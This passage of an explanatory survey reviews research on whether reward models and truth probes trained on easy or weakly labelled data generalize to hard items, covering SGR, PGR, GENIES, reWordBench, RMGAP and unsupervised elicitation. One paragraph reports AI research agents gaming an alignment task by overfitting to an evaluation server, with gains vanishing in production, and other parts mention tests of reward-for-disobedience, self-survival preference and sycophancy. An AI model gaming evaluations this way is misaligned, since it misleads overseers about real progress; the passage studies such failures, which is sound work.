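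Of the three methods Hase and colleagues compared, the probe, which scores candidates separately as a reward model does, gives the weakest support for the idea that training on easy questions carries to hard ones. They described SGR as high across datasets for in-context learning and QLoRA, the two most effective methods.

Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, in-context learning had an SGR of 97% with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. The third- and eighth-grade examples came from ARC and the college questions from MMLU, so the change of dataset may explain some of the drop. Model size made little difference. With high-school examples, SGR was close to 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

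### Difficulty as models experience it

Kordi and colleagues ignored human opinions of difficulty and used item response theory, a family of statistical methods that testing organizations use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together. Their students were language models. They chose the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

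P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a model and a question in place of the two outputs. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. If every model answers every question, ranking the questions by β gives the same order as ranking them by the share of models that got them wrong.

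The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with test results for thousands of models. Kordi and colleagues collected results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets:

- ARC;
- GSM8K;
- the level 5 problems from MATH;
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU;
- BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks;
- MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries.

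Using only a quarter of the models hardly changed the ranking of the questions. Newer models from the Qwen3 family, which were not used in the estimates, also did worse on the questions ranked as harder.

Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They trained a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy on each with its accuracy before training. They repeated this for every bin with seven instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

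The gains were mostly in bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the easiest bin improved its accuracy on easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. When the training and test bins were far apart in difficulty, accuracy often fell below that of the untrained model. This happened whether training used the easier or the harder questions. On BBH, for example, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. Accuracy on ARC barely changed in any bin. Transfer was strongest on GSM8K, where the Qwen models showed a moderate amount and the Llama models showed little.

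Single results from this experiment are noisy. An ARC bin has 117 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost five points. Kordi and colleagues also used only one random seed. The conclusion depends on the same pattern appearing in many combinations of model and dataset.

Some of the losses may come from the training method rather than the difficulty gap. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model did substantially worse than before training, so they had to use correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models instead. Training an instruction-tuned model on text unlike its own can evidently make it worse at any level of difficulty.

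The study also found that questions that are hard for people are often not hard for models. Most correlations between the Rasch estimates and human measures were below 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K. But on MATH, the correlation for reasoning steps was −0.08, and on MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be easier for models.

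In one third-grade ARC question, a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving, and the correct answer is that the ball speeds up. This question is in the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about how a dam can harm a river is in the easiest bin. Wrong answer keys don't seem to explain such cases in general, since Kordi and colleagues found only five wrong keys in the hardest bin of GSM8K, affecting less than 4% of its questions.

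### How both results can hold

The two studies sorted questions differently. College questions are hard for people, but a model that has read many textbooks may already know the answers, and a few easy examples can be enough to draw them out. Kordi and colleagues' hardest bin contains the questions that thousands of models got wrong. Models often lack the knowledge to answer these, so easy examples can't help much. Even the easiest MATH bin in that study consists of level 5 problems, which Sun and colleagues treated as hard.

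The studies also make different comparisons. SGR compares easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compare each trained model with the untrained one. Suppose a model answers 60% of hard questions correctly before training, and 57% after training on either easy or hard questions. SGR is then 100%, because easy and hard training did equally well, but Kordi and colleagues would report a loss of three percentage points. Their results on ARC, where training changed almost nothing, are therefore compatible with a high SGR.

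The two studies also started from different models. Hase and colleagues used a model with no instruction tuning, so even a few examples could improve it a lot. Kordi and colleagues used models that already knew how to answer exam questions and retrained all the weights for five passes through each bin, so training could help less and do more harm.

More recent experiments suggest that the training method matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes Qwen models trained on 802 simpler instances of multi-step tasks and tested on more complex ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used, improved accuracy on the complex instances. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards answers that are better than the model's other attempts at the same problem,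 did best.

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), which also used GRPO, reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on the hard levels of MATH after training on levels 1 to 3 than after training on all five. Training on levels 1 to 3 gave 29.0% on level 4 and 14.9% on level 5, compared with 24.9% and 12.5% for training on all five. The suggested reason is again that a small model learns little from problems it almost never solves.

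Supervised fine-tuning may work best on problems of intermediate difficulty. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by the length of their worked solutions, and found that accuracy was highest after training on problems in the middle of the range. Adding easy problems stopped helping sooner than adding hard ones did, and stronger models benefited from a wider range of difficulty. Easy data therefore looks better in experiments with small training sets, such as those of Hase and colleagues, who trained on at most 320 questions.

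When the limit is what people can judge, the data should be divided by how hard the questions are for people, because that determines which ones can have reliable labels. A question that every model gets wrong but any third-grader can answer is easy to label, so developers can include it in training. In this respect, Hase and colleagues' design is closer to the problem that reward models face. Even so, their measures, such as school grade and question length, are only stand-ins for how often a rater would choose the better of two answers.

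Difficulty for models still matters because it affects whether a reward model trained on the items people can judge will have anything useful to apply to the rest. The results are encouraging for items that are hard for people but that the model already understands. Neither study gives much reason to expect the same for items that are hard for both.

### Correct labels on easy items or imperfect labels on hard ones

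Developers can get labels for hard items by asking people to judge them and accepting more mistakes, or by paying experts. Hase and colleagues tested both possibilities with linear probes. In one experiment, they assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one. For the same budget, training on easy questions gave better accuracy on hard test questions than training on hard ones more often than not.

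In the other experiment, Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU, training on easy questions worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. An error rate of 20% is realistic for difficult material. They cite a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts were right at most 72% of the time. But their results concern how often labels are wrong, and mistakes with a pattern that a model can learn would do more damage.

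In experiments on language and chess tasks, Burns and colleagues tried discarding doubtful labels by keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak supervisor, the small model that supplied the labels, was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. Middling labels on a wide range of items were apparently more useful than better labels on a narrow range.

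A preliminary experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct labels for the 30% or 50% of questions that GPT-4 had ranked as easiest. Accuracy on the harder questions rose faster with model size than it did in their main experiments, where weak models supplied all the labels. They caution that GPT-4's rankings may have been noisy. Some hard questions may have ended up in the easy set, which would make transfer look better than it was.

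*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) examines how to spend a labeling budget. On classification tasks from Burns and colleagues' study, buying many cheap labels was best under some conditions and buying a few good ones was best under others. Under intermediate conditions, a mixture gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than either kind alone. A developer may therefore do best with reliable labels on easy items and a limited number of expert labels on hard ones.

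### Imperfect labels for preferences

Burns and colleagues also tested imperfect labels on a reward modelling task, using the human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. They trained a small model on half of the comparisons and used it to label the other half. A larger model, the student, then learned from those labels. A second copy of the larger model learned from the human labels and served as the ceiling. Their metric is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

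PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor has an accuracy of 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 75%, PGR is 67%. PGR can't be compared directly with SGR, which starts from the untrained strong model. If that model had an accuracy of 68%, the weak labels added two of the seven points available, so SGR is 29%. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained strong model as their starting point because it often did much better in their experiments than a trained weak model.

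On the language tasks, PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. On the preference task, it was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Burns and colleagues list the reason for the difference as an open question. They conclude that basic RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that are better than people at the task.

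Part of the problem was that students learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy rose at first, then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak raised PGR by about five percentage points, but finding the peak required the true labels.

First training the student to generate the responses in the comparison data, without showing it which ones people preferred, helped most. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points and, combined with stopping training at the best moment, brought it to between 30% and 40%. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have picked up hints from them about what good responses look like.

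Other improvements were less general. On the language tasks, the loss was changed to reward the student for confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap in model size. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped in chess but not on preferences. The research group EleutherAI later tried several modifications on open models, and only a confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

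Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported a much higher PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving on four published methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

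This shows that weak labels can be enough to recover almost all of a small model's ability on one preference task, but not that developers could find such a method without good labels. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents could keep checking their ideas against the true labels through an evaluation server. It also reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic describes agents gaming the task in unexpected ways, and says a key bottleneck is designing evaluations that agents can't overfit to.

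Le and colleagues separated the shortfall caused by weak labels from the shortfall caused by moving to a new dataset. Students trained directly on weak labels fell short of the ceiling by an average of 1.0 point on the dataset they trained on and 6.4 points on others. Only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points were due to the weak labels. The rest remained when the reward model learned from true labels. Penalizing the student for moving too far from its pretrained representations reduced the part due to weak labels to 0.2 points, but left an overall shortfall of 5.5.

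These results also show why reporting points is better than reporting ratios. On one safety dataset, the ceiling was only 0.08 points more accurate than the weak supervisor. A student that beat the supervisor by 1.23 points therefore had a PGR of 1,537.5%.

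## Sixty-nine tests of what a reward model has learned to prefer

A reward model can be accurate on a new dataset without having learned what its developers intended, because good answers usually share other features that it can learn instead. To look for this kind of false success, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one set of instructions and tested them on another. They did this for 69 pairs of instruction sets, which they call distribution shifts.

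Researchers can't directly check a reward model on tasks that nobody can judge. Clymer and colleagues propose predicting its performance there from similar shifts that researchers can measure, much as aerospace engineers test parts in wind tunnels before a flight. A training method that works across many measurable shifts is more likely to work across the shift to tasks nobody can judge. The prediction's reliability depends on how closely the measurable shifts resemble that one. A language model can also do well on all of the measurable tasks by imitating human judgment, which is a weakness of Burns and colleagues' experiments too.

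The main reward model used LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023, and about 650 training pairs per shift. In most pairs, one response followed the instruction and the other clearly didn't. ChatGPT wrote at least part of most of the datasets. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of them agreed with 94% of the labels on average.

| Category | Example of training data | Example of test data |
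|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
| Quality | Code with one bug against code with four or more | Better code |
| Difficulty | Easy Raven puzzles | Hard Raven puzzles |
| Similarity to pretraining data | Python | Python with altered syntax |
| Encoding | English instructions | Spanish instructions |
| Context | Mathematics questions | Stories about a character who is good at mathematics |
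| Unwanted personas | General instructions | Instructions with a $100 reward for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | Pairs in which the better response is shorter | Pairs in which it is longer |

Clymer and colleagues call the shifts in the first six categories "extreme" because the training and test data differ so much. Those in the last two are "probing" shifts, each designed to expose a particular mistake.

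### Elicitation and differential elicitation

Suppose a reward model learns from English comparisons and then gets 55% of Spanish ones right. Perhaps the underlying language model knows too little Spanish, or perhaps it knows enough but the training did not transfer. To find out, Clymer and colleagues trained the same language model on the target task itself. Their measures use three accuracies, all on the target task:

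- S, after training on the source task only;
- T, after training on the target task, with the best of the seven methods they tried;
- Z, with no training, choosing whichever response the language model finds more predictable.

Elicitation = S / T

Differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

If training on Spanish comparisons raises accuracy only from 55% to 58%, the model mostly lacks the ability, and elicitation is 55/58, or 95%. If it raises accuracy to 95%, the model could do the task but the transfer failed, and elicitation is 55/95, or 58%.

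Differential elicitation also subtracts Z, what the model could do without any comparisons. When Clymer and colleagues trained a model on Python problems and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, S was 58.8%, T was 93.9% and Z was 40.7%. Elicitation was therefore 63% and differential elicitation was 19%.

Elicitation scores can look better than they are because guessing gets half of the pairs right. When T is 95%, guessing gives an elicitation of 53%. T can also be too high. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 99% on hard logic puzzles after training on them, and Clymer and colleagues suspect that this training taught it to solve them. Some target sets also contained unintended clues, such as a prompt that always accompanied the right answer, so the researchers measured T on versions without those clues.

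### Large shifts with good results

After training on Python problems, the reward model picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Training on easy Raven puzzles, pattern-completion puzzles from intelligence tests, gave 75% on much harder ones. Training on ordinary Python gave an elicitation of 96% on Python with altered syntax. These results might suggest that the model had learned a general concept of following instructions.

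But the untrained model was already good at most of these tasks. Across the extreme shifts, differential elicitation averaged only 7%. Random guessing averaged −24%, which implies that choosing the more predictable response was right in more than 70% of pairs.

The easy-to-hard shifts in the benchmark described below gave mixed results. Training on easy general instructions produced a differential elicitation of 18% on hard ones. Training on easy programming problems produced −6% on hard ones, meaning that the trained reward model judged them slightly less well than the untrained model did.

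The quality shifts come closest to the case developers worry about, in which people can tell a bad answer from a worse one but not an excellent answer from a good one. Clymer and colleagues' scores imply that, on general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca, a reward model trained on low-quality pairs chose the better response in only 20% to 30% of high-quality pairs, well below chance. The scores also imply that the better response was the less predictable one in at least four-fifths of those pairs, so the reward model may have been favoring predictable responses. It may also have learned to prefer mediocre answers, since the better response in a low-quality pair is still mediocre.

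### What the probing tests found

Clymer and colleagues took reward models that had done well on extreme shifts and gave them probing tests. These are five of the results:

| Training data | Test | S (%) | Z (%) | T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6 | 48.3 | 91.9 |
| Python | Common misconceptions | 58.8 | 40.7 | 93.9 |
| Python | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42.4 | 18.4 | 95.2 |
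| Raven puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2 | 36.8 | 100.0 |
| Raven puzzles | Sycophancy | 94.4 | 51.6 | 96.8 |

T is above 90% in every row, so the model could do all of these tasks after training on them. Most of the failures are failures of transfer. Clymer and colleagues conclude that their reward models favoured responses that fit a persona common in internet text, such as a helpful expert or a person with ordinary human biases, and had not learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. A helpful expert gives the right answer even when the instruction asks for a wrong one, and an ordinary person falls for trick questions.

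The persona explanation fits some rows better than others. The score of 13.2% on the trick questions shows a strong preference for the wrong answer. The 45.6% on offers of a reward is close to guessing, so that model had no consistent preference for disobedience. The model trained on Raven puzzles scored almost perfectly on the sycophancy test, while a model trained on general instructions scored below chance.

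### The pull of predictable text

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, so predictable text has low perplexity. The reward models did better on test sets where the better response usually had the lower perplexity, with a correlation of 0.7 across the shifts. LLaMA-30B chose the response labeled as better at following instructions in 66% of test pairs, and the lower-perplexity response in 70%.

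This is odd, because nothing built into a reward model makes it give predictable text a high score. Its output layer starts with random weights, and reversing all the labels would reverse its preferences. Clymer and colleagues considered three explanations.

If the model simply understood predictable responses better, accuracy after transfer should rise with T, but the two were almost uncorrelated. The model may have learned to use low perplexity as a cue, since the better response had the lower perplexity in 78% of training pairs for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones. But the strength of this cue in the training set only weakly predicted whether the reward model would later make the same mistakes as the perplexity rule (a correlation of 0.2). When Clymer and colleagues trained on sets where the better response was usually the less predictable one, the link between perplexity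 and accuracy disappeared but did not reverse.

The explanation they find most interesting is that features common in pretraining data are more salient, meaning the model represents them strongly and learns them first. A helpful or agreeable persona would be one such feature, and low perplexity would only accompany it. They call their evidence for this weak. A better test would control the competing feature. Some 2026 experiments do this by adding one to the training data.

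As models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, their accuracy improved on the extreme shifts but not on the probing ones, and their mistakes overlapped more with those of the perplexity rule. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy gave some indication of where the 30-billion-parameter model would fail, since the two models' accuracies had a correlation of 0.90 across the 69 shifts.

### The fifteen-shift benchmark

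Clymer and colleagues built the GENIES benchmark from 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning had done badly. Their standard method was QLoRA, the added-weights method that Hase and colleagues also used. Its average differential elicitation was 4%, compared with the 48% it would have had if it had matched T on every shift.

The best method, Mass Mean Shift, reached 12%. It doesn't change the model's weights. It averages the model's internal activations over good responses and over bad ones, and the difference between the averages gives a direction. The method then picks whichever of two new responses lies further along that direction. QLoRA transferred worse, although it was more accurate than Mass Mean Shift (94% against 86%) when both were trained on the target tasks themselves.

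Part of this advantage exists because Clymer and colleagues chose shifts where QLoRA had failed. The two methods tied at 7% across all the extreme shifts. On the probing shifts, Mass Mean Shift led 14% to 9%.

Even Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts. It did about as well as guessing on common misconceptions, offers of a reward, a test of whether the model favours its own survival, and predicting which comment in an online debate got more votes. The last result may be weak evidence about the method, because the undergraduate who checked the data agreed with only 61% of its labels. Mass Mean Shift was below chance on the Alpaca quality shift and on the science questions that ask for a wrong answer, where its accuracy was about 10%.

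A few labels from the target task often helped a great deal. For most of the shifts that Clymer and colleagues examined, replacing 6 of the 650 training pairs with target pairs completely changed the result. Adding target pairs did not work for the shift from short to long responses, where the model continued to prefer shorter responses even when 10% of the training pairs contradicted this preference. The model may have memorized those pairs as exceptions.

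### The base model's influence in newer reward models

LLaMA-30B is obsolete, but newer reward models also keep preferences from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In an earlier test of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

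The pattern held across 54 versions of the questions. Models built on Llama ranked words about achievement relatively high, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships. The original pretrained models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the same data. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both. Because only the base model varied, this is stronger evidence that pretraining matters than the correlations in GENIES. But it concerns one-word answers, and ordinary comparisons probably contain little information about whether, say, love is better than freedom.

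Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined what reward models learn from the comparisons they are trained on. For each of two datasets of human preferences, they trained the same model on 25 overlapping subsets, then compared its predictions for each pair with and without that pair in the training data.

The model did better on training pairs the more strongly people had preferred one response, but the strength of the preference made little difference on new pairs. The model had apparently memorized the easy pairs without learning to recognize what made them easy. On new pairs, it relied too much on simple features such as length and whether the response complied with the request. Verhoeven and colleagues used a model with only 1 billion parameters, though a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

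Language models used as judges without reward-model training also favour predictable text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges prefer responses from their own model family and give each token in those responses about twice the probability they give tokens in other families' responses. Accounting for this difference reduced the family preference by 61%, though this does not prove that predictability caused the preference.

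Reward models may prefer predictable text partly because human raters do. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that human preference data favours familiar text, and finds that post-training barely changes a model judge's preference for predictable writing. If raters do share this preference, the reward model is partly copying them correctly, and more labels from the same raters won't remove it.

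### Changes of wording

A reward model that judged only whether a response follows the instruction would keep its preference when the wording changed but the meaning did not. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The changes included paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. Leading reward models became less accurate, and some changes lowered their accuracy below 50%.

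One of the clearest cases comes from RewardBench's math problems, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so some of its success on the original benchmark had come from recognizing the format.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This made it more robust, including to changes other than paraphrases, but slightly less accurate on the original benchmark.

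| Part of RewardBench | Standard model, original (%) | Standard model, changed (%) | Paraphrase-trained model, original (%) | Paraphrase-trained model, changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat, hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

In the safety part, the paraphrase-trained model's accuracy fell by less than the standard model's only because it started lower, and it was still lower after the changes. Some of the changes were also adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program. Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points.

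*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) traces such reversals to internal features that help on ordinary inputs but change sharply with the wording. Adjusting the scores according to these features restored many of the correct preferences without retraining the reward model. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), however, which tests whether reward models respect particular users' stated needs, the models' preferences stayed largely the same after paraphrasing.

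### Diverse preferences: RMGAP

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adjust to what a particular user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same task in different styles, and four prompts that each make one of the responses the best choice. In an item about armed robbery, a short formal response suits a prompt for a precise legal definition, and a long casual one suits a prompt for an explanation to use in a teenagers' safety workshop.

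Among 24 reward models, the best at picking the right response out of four was Qwen3-235B, a large general language model prompted to rank the responses. It was right 49.27% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A specially trained reward model with only 8 billion parameters scored 49.16% and had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%. The best-of-four and pairwise scores are consistent, since a model with 70% pairwise accuracy and independent, normally distributed errors would pick the right response out of four about 47% of the time.

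The two models differed much more in stability. Zhou and Li worded each prompt in three ways and counted how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three wordings. The small reward model did so for 58% of prompts, and Qwen3-235B for only 16%.

They also compared a reward model with a DPO-trained language model built on the same base. A DPO-trained model can serve as an implicit reward model, because how much training changes the probability it gives a response can be used as a score. The explicit reward model's pairwise accuracy was 62.7%, and the implicit one's was 55.4%. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* attributes this kind of gap to implicit models relying more on superficial cues in individual tokens.

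In RMGAP, unlike in GENIES, Zhou and Li tested finished reward models without controlling their training data, so a low score cannot show that training on easy comparisons failed to transfer to hard ones. The items are also not necessarily hard for people, since an ordinary reader can often tell which answer suits a teenager. The results do support Clymer and colleagues' suspicion that a reward model may score responses against a general idea of a good response and give too little weight to the prompt's specific requirements. Some of the errors may instead come from doubtful labels, because language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people inspected only a fifth of the items.

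## Easy labels and misleading features: the 2026 stress tests

Clymer and colleagues could only infer from correlations which unintended features their reward models had learned. A more direct test is to add a misleading feature and see whether accuracy falls. Canavan and colleagues did this in February 2026 to support their argument that ordinary benchmarks make easy-to-hard methods look too good. The usual test sets lack strong misleading features, contain about as many right answers as wrong ones, and include only questions with a definite answer. Real tasks that people can't judge may differ in all of these ways.

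The researchers followed the usual design, training on easy labels and using hard ones only for scoring. They used a language model that had only been pretrained. They tested methods for judging whether statements are true, so the results, like those on exam questions, are indirect evidence about reward models.

### A linear probe trained on number comparisons

Each layer of a language model represents a piece of text as several thousand numbers, called activations. Hase and colleagues also tried a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If true statements get higher totals than false ones, the weights describe a "truth direction" in the activations.

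Canavan and colleagues gave the model each statement twice, once followed by "True" and once by "False". From each set of activations they subtracted the average for that ending, which removes most of the difference caused by the word itself. If φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the resulting activations and w is the list of weights, then

truth score = w · φ⁺ − w · φ⁻

The easy-to-hard probe was trained on 1,980 labelled statements from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which is false. It then had to judge political statements, online comments and solutions to word problems. Comparing numbers teaches a model nothing about politics, so the hope is that the model already represents truth in the same way on every topic and that a small set of clear examples is enough to locate that representation.

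Marks and Tegmark found some support for this. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were over 95% accurate at recognizing correct Spanish translations in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison, so a probe trained on only one kind could learn something other than truth. Canavan and colleagues used only "larger than" statements and ran most experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters. Adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets made little difference in preliminary tests, so the one-sided training set is probably not the whole problem.

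### Unsupervised elicitation

The rival approach, unsupervised elicitation, uses no labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for the labels that fit together best according to a pretrained model. It scores a labelled dataset D as

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

To calculate P(D), the model predicts each label from all the other examples and their labels, and the algorithm adds up the log probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled correct. Without I(D), the algorithm could make the labels predictable by giving every item the same one. The constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time, keeping any change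 that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it.

On GSM8K solutions, a model trained on ICM's labels was 77.0% accurate, compared with 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On pairs of chat responses from Alpaca, training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training on crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons that ICM had labelled, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels.

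*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) showed that these benchmarks are easy to do well on. On Alpaca, a prompt containing a single example with a random label did almost as well as one with several correctly labelled examples. Simple label-free methods did almost as well as training on small sets of correct labels. With the full training sets, correct labels added about ten percentage points, while the label-free methods gained less or collapsed. The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM, whose label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

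A label-free method can find only what is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the task contained no information about this preference.

An older method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), shows why consistency isn't enough. It trains a probe to give a probability p⁺ to the version of a statement ending in "True" and p⁻ to the version ending in "False", with the loss

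loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages probabilities near 0.5. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose half the questions end with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". A probe that always gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for "Banana", and the reverse for "Shed", has zero loss even though its output depends only on the last word. When the researchers added these words to film reviews at random, label-free methods often sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to chance.

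### A professor's opinion and a politician's party

Easy labels should help, since they at least show what the developer means by "true". To test whether they help enough, Canavan and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and added a feature to one of the two, chosen at random. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the chosen solution's answer, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead changed the chosen solution's punctuation, and within 2 points when they changed its tense.

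They suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it is the most salient of these features. But they inferred salience from the loss of accuracy, so this explanation is hard to test. A simpler explanation is that professors are usually right about school mathematics, so their opinion is useful evidence when a model is uncertain, while exclamation marks are not. Either way, the result is worrying for hard items, where respected people may be wrong and nobody can correct them.

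In LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, political stance already served as the misleading feature. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. The prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, but the predictions of every method except one kind of ensemble agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones. This was true even of the easy-to-hard probe, whose training data contained only numbers.

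Ignorance may explain some of this failure. A small model may not know whether a politician's figures are right, but it can usually tell the politician's side from the wording. Ignorance is less likely to explain the results on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, the answers from nearly all the methods matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as they matched the labels for sexual explicitness. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which uses the model's own answers as examples in the next round of prompts.

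In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such failures. They measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true item scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts, logic or ethics, generally worked on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. The model therefore has a general truth direction, but probes trained on narrow data don't find it. However, the broader training data included labelled sycophantic lies, which a developer with only easy labels may lack.

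### Confidence on questions without an answer

Canavan and colleagues also mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and political claims scores in between. They measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the mathematics:

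relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²)

G stands for the scores on GSM8K, P for the scores on political claims, and μ for their averages. If the averages are equal, relative confidence is 90% when the standard deviation is 3 for G and 1 for P, and 50% when the standard deviations are equal.

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, though some ranked the GSM8K solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). If the political and mathematical scores have the same average, a figure of 60% means that the political scores vary about 82% as much as the mathematical ones. If the averages differ, a low figure can mean that the method has merely learned to tell mathematics from politics, as happened with CCS. Bootstrapped prompting failed differently, by ending up labelling all politically liberal answers as correct, according to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety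 of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work.

The researchers trained the easy-to-hard probe only on statements that were either true or false. A supervised probe did much better when they trained it on both these statements and political claims, with a target of 0.5 for the political claims. Developers can use this method only if they know which questions have no answer.

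Label-free methods also tended to do worse when nearly all their training examples were of one kind, such as safe computer commands. The easy-to-hard probe avoids this problem because it doesn't train on those examples.

### Attempted remedies

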